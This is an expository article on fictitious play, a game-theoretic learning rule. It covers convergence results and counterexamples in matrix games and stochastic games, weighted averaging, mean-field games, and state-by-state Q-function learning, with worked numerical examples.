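# Fictitious play in stochastic games: how it works, where it converges and where it does not

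## Stochastic games and the fictitious-play rule

Fictitious play is a learning rule for players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player records every opponent's actions, treats the recorded frequencies as that opponent's strategy, and takes the action that has the highest expected payoff against those strategies. George W. Brown proposed the rule at the RAND Corporation around 1950 as a method for computing the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists have since studied it mostly as a model of how players with limited foresight might reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

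Brown proposed fictitious play for a single game with fixed payoffs. In many situations, though, the players' choices also change the game they will face next. When firms compete for a market, for example, this year's decisions affect both this year's profits and the position from which each firm starts next year. Stochastic games are the standard model of such situations.

### The model and its equilibria

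A finite stochastic game, or Markov game, has finitely many states and gives each player finitely many actions. At each step the players see the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. The resulting action profile a gives player i a stage payoff rⁱ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later payoffs, so player i tries to maximize the expected value of

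rⁱ(s₀, a₀) + γ rⁱ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rⁱ(s₂, a₂) + …

A player could condition each choice on the whole history of play. A stationary strategy instead assigns each state a mixed action (a probability distribution over actions), regardless of how or when play reached that state. A stationary equilibrium is a profile of stationary strategies from which no player gains by deviating. Only stationary deviations need to be checked, because a player whose opponents all use stationary strategies faces a one-person decision problem, which always has an optimal solution that depends only on the state.

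Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model and settled the two-player zero-sum case. There was no discount factor in the original version. Instead, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry describes it, play had a positive chance of ending at every step, and a constant stopping chance of 1 − γ has the same effect on expected totals as discounting by γ. Let v(s) be the amount player 1 can guarantee from state s onward. These amounts satisfy, for every state,

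v(s) = val[ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where r is player 1's payoff, the sum runs over next states s′, and val is the minimax value of the matrix game in brackets. If someone changes the numbers v on the right by at most d, the matrix entries move by at most γd, and so does val. The equations therefore define a contraction, which has exactly one solution, and players who use optimal mixed actions in each state's matrix game are in stationary equilibrium.

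With more players or general payoffs, there is no minimax value to rely on. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, kept the contraction argument and added a fixed-point argument. When the other players follow a stationary profile x, each player faces a one-person problem, which has a unique optimal value in every state by the same contraction argument. The strategies that attain these values form a convex set that depends on x regularly enough for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply. The theorem then gives a profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Fink also let the players have different discount factors.

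These are existence results. In the zero-sum case all stationary equilibria give the same values, but with general payoffs different equilibria can give very different values. Fink's argument does not explain how players who start with mistaken beliefs about each other would reach any of them. Fictitious play is one possible explanation.

### Fictitious play in one repeated game

Suppose there is only one state, so that the same payoffs recur every round. Player i starts with a belief about each opponent j, a probability distribution π̂ʲ₀ over j's actions, and in round k chooses an action that maximizes expected payoff against the current beliefs. After seeing what j actually did, player i updates

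π̂ʲₖ₊₁ = π̂ʲₖ + αₖ (aʲₖ − π̂ʲₖ),

where aʲₖ stands for the distribution that puts probability one on the observed action. If the initial belief counts as one observation, then αₖ = 1/(k + 2) and the belief is simply an average. A player needs to know only their own payoffs and to see the others' actions.

Matching pennies illustrates the rule. Two players each choose heads or tails; player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2's payoffs are the reverse. In the only equilibrium, both play heads with probability one half. Suppose each player starts out believing that the other plays heads with probability 0.7. In the first round, player 1 plays heads to match, and player 2 plays tails to differ. With a step size of one half, player 2's belief about player 1 rises to 0.85 and player 1's belief about player 2 falls to 0.35. Player 1 now switches to tails, and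 player 2 stays with tails. With a step size of one third, player 2's belief falls to 0.567 and player 1's to 0.233. After one more round of tails from player 1, player 2's belief drops below one half, and player 2 switches to heads.

| Rounds | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Belief that player 1 plays heads, after the run | Belief that player 2 plays heads, after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
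| 1 | heads | tails | 0.850 | 0.350 |
| 2–3 | tails | tails | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| 4–6 | tails | heads | 0.243 | 0.529 |
| 7–10 | heads | heads | 0.518 | 0.700 |
| 11–15 | heads | tails | 0.669 | 0.481 |
| 16–21 | tails | tails | 0.486 | 0.350 |
| 22–28 | tails | heads | 0.369 | 0.507 |

The pattern continues forever, and the nth run lasts exactly n rounds, because each run cancels the lead that one action built up in the previous run and then lasts one more round. The history grows faster than the runs, so at the end of the hundredth run, after 5,050 rounds, both beliefs lie within 0.01 of one half.

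The frequencies converge even though the actions do not, and no player in this example ever randomizes. Late in the process, an observer could predict the next hundred rounds almost perfectly. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls this learning "only in the weak sense". It also gives a modified rule under which the strategies used in each period converge too, in games where beliefs already converge under the ordinary rule.

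The difference can matter a good deal for what players earn. For example, take a coordination game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 believes that player 2 plays A with probability 0.7, and player 2 believes that player 1 plays A with probability 0.3, then player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. Each then adjusts toward the other's last choice, so they play B and A in the next round, then A and B again, and never choose the same action. Their beliefs converge to probability 1/2 on each action, which is a mixed equilibrium with an expected payoff of 1/2 for each player, but they actually earn 0. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits Fudenberg and Kreps with the observation that convergence of beliefs is a poor test for games of this kind.

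### Where beliefs are known to converge

In *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, Berger (2003) says that a game has the fictitious-play property if the beliefs in every fictitious-play process converge to the set of Nash equilibria. This convergence is global, meaning that it holds from every starting belief. The property does not determine which equilibrium the players approach, and in the coordination game they can end up at one that is worse for both than either of the others.

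Beliefs also need not settle on a single equilibrium when there are many. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, constructs a zero-sum game in which player 1's payoffs are 1, 0 and 1/4 in the first row and 0, 1 and 1/4 in the second. Every probability between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first row is optimal for player 1. Moon proves that if player 1's frequencies start outside that interval, or with no prior belief, they approach it and then keep moving, however the players break ties. When beliefs do converge to a point, that point is an equilibrium, because an action that is not a best response to the limiting beliefs would eventually stop being played and its frequency would fall to zero.

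Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that finite two-player zero-sum games have the fictitious-play property under any tie-breaking rule. Her proof compares two totals after t rounds: the most player 1 could have earned by playing one action throughout against player 2's past choices, and the least player 2 could have conceded by playing one action throughout against player 1's. Apart from the effect of the starting values, the first total divided by t is at least the value of the game and the second divided by t is at most that value, so the gap between these averages vanishes only at equilibrium. Robinson divides the history into long blocks. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players are playing a smaller game, and induction on the size of the matrix keeps the growth of the gap between the totals small. If every action is a best response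 at some moment in the block, the actions' totals must be close together, and the gap at the end is at most four times the largest payoff times the length of the block. In both cases, the gap between the totals grows more slowly than t.

Fictitious play also converges in a second large class of games, those in which the players' interests coincide, with any number of players. Monderer and Shapley (1996) show in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that payoffs need not be equal, as long as the players' best responses to mixed strategies are the same as in some game with equal payoffs. Weighted potential games meet this condition. Such a game has a single function F of the action profile, called the potential, and when one player switches actions, that player's payoff changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in F. A player who maximizes expected payoff therefore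 chooses as if the payoff were F.

In ordinal potential games, F has to match only the sign of each gain. The equivalence then fails, because a best response to a mixed belief depends on how large the gains are. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, avoided this problem for two players by returning to Brown's original rule, in which the players update in turn. Under that rule, every switch follows a path of improvements, each made by one player alone. An ordinal potential rules out cycles of such improvements, so play must stop at a pure equilibrium. The proof requires the game to be nondegenerate, meaning that no player has two actions with equal payoffs against the same action of the opponent. With the now usual simultaneous updating, both players can switch at once, as in the coordination game above, and Berger left that case open.

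Ties also matter in the smallest games. In 1961 Miyasawa proved that fictitious play converges in 2×2 games under a particular tie-breaking rule, but Moon reports that Monderer and Sela found a 2×2 game in which it fails to converge under a different rule. Their game is degenerate, and beliefs converge in all nondegenerate 2×2 games whatever the tie-breaking rule.

The result extends to nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number n. Berger's working paper proves it for a continuous-time version of the process by plotting the beliefs in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is the frequency of player 1's first action, and the vertical coordinate is that action's current advantage over the second. The path moves to the right when it is above the horizontal axis and to the left when it is below. It cannot cross itself, so a path that failed to converge would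 have to approach a closed polygon. A comparison of similar triangles shows that no such polygon exists. The published version, *Fictitious play in 2 X n games* (Berger, 2005), extends the theorem to discrete rounds. The theorem depends on players maximizing expected payoff. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) constructs a 2×3 game in which the continuous-time process fails to converge when the two-action player judges each action by the average of its worst outcomes.

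### Shapley's cycle

Fictitious play can fail to converge when each player has only three actions, even with ordinary payoffs. The standard example is the following game from Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). Player 1 chooses the row, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
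| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the unique equilibrium, both players use all three actions equally often. Suppose they begin with row 1 and column 1. Player 1 keeps playing row 1, since each round of column 1 makes it look better. Player 2 earns nothing there and eventually switches to column 3, the winning reply to row 1. Row 3 would now be better for player 1, but row 1 is still the best reply to player 2's past play, so player 1 doesn't switch until column 3 has appeared as often as column 1. Then player 1 moves to row 3, player 2 moves to column 2, and play continues to cycle through six cells: (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1).

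Play in matching pennies also cycles, but beliefs converge because the runs lengthen more slowly than in Shapley's game. In Shapley's game, each run eventually lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the real root of θ³ − θ² = 1), so each full circuit takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The latest run then fills about a third of the history, enough to pull the frequencies well away from equilibrium each time. In matching pennies, the latest run's share after n runs is 2/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero.

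Shapley proved that the cycle persists under any tie-breaking convention, when players alternate moves, and in continuous time, for a family of games whose payoffs are ordered in the same way. The players' combined payoff is 1 in every cell of the cycle, compared with an expected 2/3 in equilibrium.

### What a second state changes

In all of these games, a player can find a best response by considering only the current round's payoff, because today's action has no effect on later payoffs. This is no longer true when a second state is added. Suppose that in state X player 1 can stay, receiving 1 and remaining in X, or go, receiving nothing and moving play to state Y. In Y each player chooses heads or tails, player 1 receives 4 if the choices match and nothing otherwise, and play returns to X. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 receives, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

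Staying for two steps is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A trip to Y also takes two steps and is worth 0.9 × 4m, where m is the probability of player 2's more frequent action in Y. If player 2 mixes evenly in Y, the trip is worth 1.8 and player 1 should stay. If player 1 believes that player 2 plays heads in Y 60 percent of the time, the trip appears to be worth 2.16 and player 1 goes. Player 1's choice in X thus depends on a belief about player 2's behavior in Y, which player 1 can correct only by going there.

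In *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) identify the resulting difficulty for the theory. At each state the players face an auxiliary stage game, whose payoffs are the stage payoff plus the discounted payoff expected from the next state on. As the players learn about one state, the payoffs of the auxiliary games at other states change. Robinson's theorem assumes a fixed payoff matrix, so it does not cover games whose payoffs change while the players are still learning to play them.

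## Best replies to the opponent's whole strategy

The most direct way to extend fictitious play to a stochastic game is to treat an entire stationary strategy as a single action. In each round, every player chooses a pure stationary strategy, which assigns one action to each state. The players then average these choices state by state. For example, if player 2 has assigned left to state s in 30 of the first 100 rounds, player 1 believes that player 2 plays left there with probability 0.3. Player 1 then chooses the strategy that earns the most against these beliefs over the whole game. Player 1 never needs to randomize, because some pure stationary strategy is always a best reply. When there is only one state, the rule is ordinary fictitious play.

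Under this rule, a pair of whole strategies always earns the same amount, so the payoffs do not change while the players learn. The averaging causes a different problem.

### How averaging distorts payoffs

In a matrix game, a player's payoff against the opponent's average action equals the average of the payoffs against the opponent's past actions. Robinson's proof uses this equality to get a result about frequencies from the total payoffs against past actions. In a stochastic game, averaging stationary strategies state by state does not preserve the equality.

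*Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Leslie, Perkins and Xu, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single player. In the starting state, the player can wait, which gives a payoff of 0 and keeps play there, or gamble, which gives a payoff of 1 but moves play to a trap with probability one half. The trap gives a payoff of −4 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected payoff is 0 from always waiting and about −30.9 from always gambling. If the player tosses a coin once, at the outset, to choose between these two strategies, the expected payoff is halfway between them, about −15.5. State-by-state averaging is instead equivalent to tossing a coin at every step, which gives an expected payoff of about −26.2, because a player who keeps gambling half the time is certain to fall into the trap eventually.

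If ρ is the probability of gambling at each step, the expected payoff is

U(ρ) = (1 − 3γ)ρ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γρ/2)].

This function is convex in ρ whenever γ is above one third. Hofbauer and Sorin's general convergence theorem for games with continuous strategy spaces therefore does not apply, because it requires each player's payoff to be concave in that player's own strategy. Baudin and Laraki (2021), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that payoffs need not even be quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two stationary strategies can earn less than either of them. Gradient methods therefore have no guarantee of reaching even a local equilibrium.

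The players could avoid the distortion by writing out one large matrix game with a row or column for every pure stationary strategy. If the stochastic game is zero-sum, so is the matrix game, and fictitious play converges in it. But as Leslie and colleagues note, a player using a mixed strategy in the matrix game picks a pure strategy at random once, at the start, which is different from using a stationary strategy that randomizes at every visit to a state. The matrix also grows quickly. With two actions in each of ten states, a player has 1,024 pure stationary strategies.

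### A counterexample with two states

Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007), in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*, found a game in which state-by-state averaging fails to converge. In each of the game's two states, player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right. The players care about their long-run average payoff per step, with no discounting. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

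| Player 1's action | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right | Chance that the next state is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 7, 1 | 2, 0 | 4, 1 | 0.1 |

Only player 1's action affects the next state, and it has the same effect in both states. Play keeps returning to both states whatever the players do, so the long-run averages do not depend on the starting state.

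On its own, each state is a nondegenerate 2×2 game, in which beliefs converge. State 1 is a coordination game, and in state 2 bottom always pays player 1 more than top. The transitions create a conflict between the two states. Player 1 can earn 7 in state 1 by playing bottom against right, but bottom usually moves play to state 2. To get back quickly, player 1 has to play top in state 2, which pays 2 less than bottom.

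Player 2 plays left with probability y₁ in state 1 and y₂ in state 2. Each strategy is written as a pair of letters, so TB means that player 1 plays top in state 1 and bottom in state 2, and LR means that player 2 plays left in state 1 and right in state 2. The game spends 90 percent of the time in state 1 under TT, 10 percent under BB, and 50 percent under TB or BT. These shares give the average payoffs in the next table. Player 2 cannot influence the transitions and earns 1 by playing left against top or right against bottom, so player 2's best reply in each state is to match player 1's more frequent action there.

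| Player 1's strategy | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's best reply | Point (y₁, y₂) that this reply leads toward | Player 1's best reply at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB | 4 − y₁ − y₂ | LR | (1, 0) | BB |
| BB | 4.3 − 0.7y₁ − 1.8y₂ | RR | (0, 0) | BT |
| BT | 4.5 − 3.5y₁ − y₂ | RL | (0, 1) | TT |
| TT | 3.8 − 1.8y₁ − 0.2y₂ | LL | (1, 1) | TB |

All four of player 1's payoffs equal 3.35 when y₁ = 1/5 and y₂ = 9/20. In the unique stationary equilibrium, player 2 uses these probabilities, player 1 plays top with probability 1/2 in each state, and player 2 earns 0.5.

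In a square with y₁ on the horizontal axis and y₂ on the vertical axis, each of player 1's strategies is the best reply in one region. The four regions meet at the equilibrium point, and each contains one corner of the square. Four straight lines separate them:

- y₂ = 3/8 + 3y₁/8, running right from the equilibrium point, between TB and BB;
- y₂ = 7y₁/2 − 1/4, running down, between BB and BT;
- y₂ = 7/8 − 17y₁/8, running up and to the left, between BT and TT;
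- y₂ = y₁ + 1/4, running up and to the right, between TT and TB.

When player 1 settles on a strategy, player 2's best reply moves the frequencies toward a corner where that strategy is no longer best. Player 1 then changes action in one state, player 2 eventually follows in the same state, and play goes around the square. If the players start with TT and LL, and keep their current strategies whenever they are indifferent, the process begins like this:

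| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | y₁ after the run | y₂ after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TT | LL | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2–3 | TB | LL | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4–5 | TB | LR | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 6–11 | BB | LR | 1.000 | 0.273 |
| 12–143 | BB | RR | 0.077 | 0.021 |
| 144–285 | BT | RR | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 286–2,070 | BT | RL | 0.005 | 0.864 |
| 2,071–4,131 | TT | RL | 0.003 | 0.932 |
| 4,132–15,353 | TT | LL | 0.732 | 0.982 |

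In round 15,354 player 1 returns to TB, and the same eight combinations follow in the same order. The frequencies are still far from their equilibrium values of 0.20 and 0.45.

### Why the cycle does not shrink

Fictitious play can cycle and still converge, as it does in matching pennies. To rule out convergence here, Schoenmakers and colleagues study a simplified path on which both players change strategy at the same moment. Within each region, the frequencies then move in a straight line toward one corner.

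Suppose the path starts on the line between TB and BB, at the point

(y₁, y₂) = (1/5 + ε, 9/20 + 3ε/8),

where ε measures the distance from equilibrium. In the BB region player 2 plays RR, so both coordinates shrink by a common factor. When the path reaches the line between BB and BT, that factor is 1/(1 + 12.5ε). On the next leg, toward (0, 1), the quantities that shrink together are y₁ and 1 − y₂, and similar calculations apply to the legs toward (1, 1) and (1, 0). The denominator grows to 1 + 80ε, then 1 + 267.5ε, and finally 1 + 380ε. When the path returns to its starting line,

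y₁ = (1/5 + 301ε) / (1 + 380ε).

Subtracting 1/5 gives the new distance:

ε′ = 225ε / (1 + 380ε).

A circuit leaves the distance unchanged only at the equilibrium, where ε = 0, or when 1 + 380ε = 225, which gives ε = 56/95 ≈ 0.589. The slope of the map is 225/(1 + 380ε)², which equals 225 at the equilibrium, so each circuit multiplies a very small error by about 225. At ε = 56/95 the slope is 1/225, so after a small disturbance the path returns almost completely to this orbit within one circuit.

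The orbit attracts every path that starts away from equilibrium, as the reciprocal of ε shows:

1/ε′ = 380/225 + (1/225)(1/ε).

Each circuit therefore divides the difference between 1/ε and 95/56 by 225. If ε starts at 0.001, it is 0.163 after one circuit, 0.583 after two and 0.589 after three. On the orbit, y₁ moves between about 0.02 and 0.79, and y₂ between about 0.08 and 0.95. The history also becomes 225 times as long with each circuit, compared with about ten times in Shapley's 3×3 game.

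In the actual process player 2 reacts later, because player 1's frequency in the relevant state first has to pass one half. Until then, player 2's frequencies keep moving toward the old corner, and so further out. Schoenmakers and colleagues use this to prove that the process always stays outside the orbit. From a point outside the orbit in the BB region, player 2's next choice moves the frequencies either toward (1, 0), which is outward, or toward (0, 0), along a line that ends at the same corner as the orbit's own line in that region. Two different lines to the same corner cannot cross before they reach it, so the frequencies stay outside. The same argument works in the other regions, and the process starts outside the orbit, at (1, 1). Since the best replies continue to cycle, the frequencies could converge only to the point where all four regions meet, and staying outside the orbit keeps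 them away from it.

### The zero-sum question

The failure is caused by a cycle of best replies between players whose interests are only partly opposed, as in Shapley's 3×3 game. Curved payoffs are not the cause, because player 2 does not influence the transitions, so player 1's payoffs are linear in y₁ and y₂ and the boundaries between the regions are straight. The example shows that adding a second state can destroy convergence even when each player has only two actions per state, but we can therefore infer little from it about zero-sum games.

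It also does not apply to discounted games. Average payoffs raise separate difficulties. Some games with average payoffs have no equilibrium, for example, although games with a single controller, like this one, always have one. Schoenmakers and colleagues stress that the process is not a way of actually playing the game. In each round the players reveal what they would do in every state, whereas in actual play they would see only one action per step, in the current state.

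The 2007 paper ends with an open question, apparently still unanswered, about whether the process converges in zero-sum stochastic games. The closest result may be one by Perkins (2013), which Leslie and colleagues describe. Perkins studied a continuous-time process in which each player evaluates an action by its immediate payoff plus the future payoff that both players' current strategies would produce. He proved convergence only for sufficiently impatient players. Impatience helps because it limits how much a change of strategy in one state affects the payoffs in another.

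In 1982, Vrieze and Tijs showed convergence in discounted zero-sum games for a different process, in which players best-respond in the auxiliary stage game at each state, using a continuation payoff common to both. Sayin and colleagues explain that the common payoff keeps every auxiliary game zero-sum, but the rule updates it from only one player's estimate, which is hard to justify as a description of how two people learn. The method also updates all states at every step, so Baudin and Laraki regard it as a way to compute the value of a game rather than a learning procedure.

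### Weighting strategies by how often they reach a state

In some games, weighting each strategy by how often it reaches a state removes the distortion. Suppose a player has used two strategies equally often. One reaches a certain state with probability 0.9 and plays L there, and the other reaches it with probability 0.1 and plays R. State-by-state averaging gives L a probability of 50 percent. But a player who picks one of the two strategies at random reaches the state and plays L with probability 0.45, and reaches it and plays R with probability 0.05. L is therefore played on 90 percent of visits to the state, which is the probability the weighted average gives it.

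The method works exactly in finite games with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they have seen or done. Poker is a familiar example. At each decision point s, a player with perfect recall can have made only one sequence of earlier choices. Let xₖ(s) be the product of the probabilities that strategy πₖ gives to those choices. The weighted average of the strategies is

π̄(a | s) = Σₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σₖ xₖ(s).

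This is the right average because the product of π̄'s probabilities along any path through the game equals the plain average of the corresponding products for the past strategies. In the product for π̄, the denominator at each decision point cancels the total from the point before. The other players and chance contribute a separate factor to the path's probability, which does not depend on which πₖ the player uses. Expected payoffs against π̄ therefore equal the average of the expected payoffs against the past strategies, whatever the opponent does.

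This restores the property that Robinson's proof needs. The process is now equivalent to fictitious play in the large matrix game of whole strategies, so it converges in two-player zero-sum games, but the players never have to write out the matrix. They can find a best reply by working backward from the end of the game and store the average as one mixed action per decision point. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver used this construction in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2015). In practice it changes only the step size. If x̄(s) is the weight of the current average at s and x(s) is the weight of the new best reply, the usual step α becomes

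α x(s) / [(1 − α) x̄(s) + α x(s)].

In the example above, the step shrinks from one half to one tenth when the player adds the second strategy, and the probability of L falls from 1 to 0.9. In general-sum games the weighting still gives the right payoffs, but it cannot guarantee convergence, because fictitious play can cycle even in a matrix game.

A similar average works for a single player in a discounted stochastic game, where a strategy can visit the same state many times. At each state, the average weights each strategy by its discounted number of visits there. In the game with the trap, the starting state's weight is 10 for always waiting and about 1.82 for always gambling. The weighted average therefore gambles with probability 2/13, or about 15 percent, and its expected payoff is −15.5, the same as that of the coin toss at the outset.

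### Large populations and continuous time

Weighted averaging is also useful in mean-field games, which model a very large population of similar players. A single player has no noticeable effect on the population and so faces a one-person problem. In an equilibrium, the strategy that everyone uses is optimal given the distribution of players it produces. Each round of fictitious play computes a best reply to the average of the distributions from earlier rounds. If a player's movements depend only on that player's own state and action, mixing strategies mixes the distributions they produce in the same proportions. The strategy that produces the average distribution then weights each past strategy, at each state and time, by how many players it brings there.

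Baudin and Laraki list mean-field games among the classes in which fictitious play converges, citing Perrin and colleagues (2020), whose *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* gives a rate of 1/t in continuous time. The result requires a monotonicity condition, due to Lasry and Lions, which roughly says that an activity becomes less attractive as more players take it up. A short calculation shows where the rate comes from. Let m be the average distribution of players over times, states and actions, r the list of payoffs that it creates, and b the distribution that a best reply would produce. The possible gain from switching to a best reply is

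φ = r·b − r·m.

Under continuous-time fictitious play, m moves toward b at the rate ṁ = (b − m)/t. The gain then changes for two reasons:

dφ/dt = −φ/t + t(ṙ·ṁ).

The first term comes from the population moving toward the best reply, and the second from the resulting changes in payoffs. Under monotonicity, payoffs fall where the population grows, so the second term is never positive. Therefore tφ never increases, and φ is at most a constant divided by t. Without monotonicity, the second term could be positive and cancel the decrease in φ from the first.

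In mean-field games of optimal stopping, each player makes a single decision, such as when to sell an asset or leave a market. These games are harder because many players may leave at once, and a small change in the population can shift the best time to leave in ways that are hard to control. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) has players choose the probability of having stopped by each date instead of a definite stopping time. Fictitious play can average these probabilities directly, whereas it would have to weight the rate of stopping among the remaining players by how many remain.

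Dianetti and colleagues also add a bonus for randomness to the payoff, which makes it strictly concave and favors gradual stopping over an abrupt exit. They prove that fictitious play converges in the modified game under the Lasry–Lions condition. They also prove convergence, with a separate algorithm, when payoffs are supermodular, meaning that players have more reason to continue when others do. As the bonus shrinks to zero, equilibria of the modified game approach equilibria of the original, at least along a subsequence. Under the Lasry–Lions condition, the whole sequence converges.

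In a stochastic differential game, a finite number of players continuously steer a shared state that is also subject to random shocks. Researchers in this field often use "fictitious play" to mean a process without averaging, in which every player finds a best reply in each round to the strategies the others used in the previous round. This process can easily cycle in a matrix game, as it does in matching pennies, but it can converge in a differential game if each player's best reply changes smoothly, and not too strongly, with the others' strategies.

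Andersson, Andersson and Ljung (2026) prove in *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs in finite-player stochastic differential games* that the error after m rounds is at most CKᵐ for some K below 1. The equations in the title jointly describe how the state and each player's expected cost evolve. The theorem assumes that every player always has a unique best action and that a change in the others' actions shifts the best actions by less than the change itself. It also requires either a uniform bound on how sharply expected costs vary with the state, sufficiently small coefficients, or a short time horizon. In an experiment on interbank lending with 2 and 20 players, the error fell at the predicted geometric rate. The main theoretical weakness is an assumption, not verified in the paper, that the strategies remain equally smooth in every round.

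### Why weighting is not enough in general

In a two-player stochastic game where both players influence the transitions, the correct weights for averaging player 2's past strategies depend on the strategy player 1 is about to choose. Play can reach a state by several routes, and the probability of each route depends on both players. One of player 2's past strategies may reach the state more often than another if player 1 favors one route, but less often if player 1 favors a different route. This cannot happen in a game with perfect recall, because player 1's contribution to the probability of reaching a state is the same for every past strategy of player 2 and cancels out of the weights.

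A zero-sum game with a single controller is an exception. Only the controller's strategies affect how often play visits each state, so their weights do not depend on the other player, and the other player's strategies need no weights. With this weighting, payoffs are linear in each player's average, and for a fixed starting state Robinson's theorem gives convergence in the discounted case. This does not answer the question from 2007, which concerned unweighted averages.

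When both players influence the transitions and the game has a fixed length, they can still use weighted averages if they treat every possible history as a separate decision point. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, and the resulting strategies may depend on the whole history. A discounted game without a final step has infinitely many histories. To learn stationary strategies in such games, players can instead best-respond in the auxiliary stage game at the current state while gradually revising their estimates of the other states' values.

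## Playing and learning state by state

To choose well in the current state, a player has to know what each action profile there is worth, counting both the payoff it gives now and the states it may lead to. In a two-player game, suppose that player i's opponent uses the stationary strategy π⁻ⁱ and that player i will reply to it as well as possible from the next step on. In state s, action profile a is then worth

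Qⁱ(s, a) = rⁱ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) vⁱ(s′)

to player i, where the sum runs over next states s′. The continuation payoffs vⁱ(s′) depend in turn on the same table Qⁱ:

vⁱ(s′) = max over aⁱ of Σ π⁻ⁱ(s′, a⁻ⁱ) Qⁱ(s′, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ),

where this sum runs over the opponent's actions a⁻ⁱ. Together the equations have exactly one solution, by the same contraction argument as Shapley's. The table Qⁱ is player i's Q-function, a name from reinforcement learning.

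For a fixed state s, the numbers Qⁱ(s, a) are player i's payoffs in the auxiliary stage game at s. This is an ordinary one-shot game, so averaging the opponent's actions in it, unlike averaging whole strategies, does not distort payoffs. But the players do not know the auxiliary game's payoffs in advance, because those payoffs depend on how the opponent behaves in all the other states.

### A two-state example

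Consider a zero-sum game with states A and B and a discount factor of 1/2. In A each player has a first and a second action. Player 1 receives 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Play then moves to B with probability 3/4 if both players chose their first action, and with probability 1/4 otherwise. In B neither player has a choice. Player 1 receives 4.7 and play returns to A.

If player 2 always used the first action in A, player 1 would always match it, and the equations above would give v¹(A) ≈ 4.02 and v¹(B) ≈ 6.71. In equilibrium player 1 gets much less, 1.4 from A and 5.4 from B. The value of B is easy to check, since 4.7 + ½ × 1.4 = 5.4. In A, the discounted continuation payoff is

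½ (¾ × 5.4 + ¼ × 1.4) = 2.2

after both players use their first action, and

½ (¼ × 5.4 + ¾ × 1.4) = 1.2

after any other pair. Adding the stage payoffs of 1 and −1 gives player 1's payoffs in the auxiliary stage game at A:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Player 1: second | 0.2 | 2.2 |

If player 2 uses the first action with probability q, player 1's two actions are equally good when 3.2q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2q + 2.2(1 − q), so q = 2/5. Each action then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1.4, as required. The matrix is symmetric, so player 1 also uses the first action with probability 2/5.

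In plain matching pennies both probabilities would be 1/2. The transitions change them because B is worth 4 more than A to player 1, and a match on the first action makes B more likely by 1/2. After discounting, this adds 1 to the top left cell. Player 1 uses the first action less often, even though it can lead to the better state, because player 2 has more to lose from a match on that action. If player 1 mixed evenly, player 2 would always choose the second action, and player 1 could expect only about 1.04 from A.

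### What the players do in each round

In the rule of Sayin and colleagues, each player keeps a belief about the opponent's mixed action in every state and an estimate of their own Q-function. Both can start anywhere. Round k has four steps:

1. Both players observe the current state s.
2. Player 1 takes an action a¹ that maximizes Σ π̂²ₖ(s, a²) Q̂¹ₖ(s, a¹, a²), where the sum runs over player 2's actions. Player 2 does the same with their own belief and estimate, and both may break ties as they like.
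3. Each player sees the other's action and updates the belief for state s. Player 1's new belief is

   π̂²ₖ₊₁(s) = π̂²ₖ(s) + α (a²ₖ − π̂²ₖ(s)).

4. Each player updates the Q-estimate for every action profile a in state s. Player 1's new estimate is

   Q̂¹ₖ₊₁(s, a) = Q̂¹ₖ(s, a) + β [ r¹(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v̂¹ₖ(s′) − Q̂¹ₖ(s, a) ].

The continuation payoff in step 4 is the best that player 1 could get in the auxiliary game at s′, given the belief and estimate from before this round's updates:

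v̂¹ₖ(s′) = max over a¹ of Σ π̂²ₖ(s′, a²) Q̂¹ₖ(s′, a¹, a²).

The step sizes depend on how many times play has visited the current state. On the cth visit to s, the players use α = α_c and β = β_c. They leave their beliefs and estimates for all other states unchanged.

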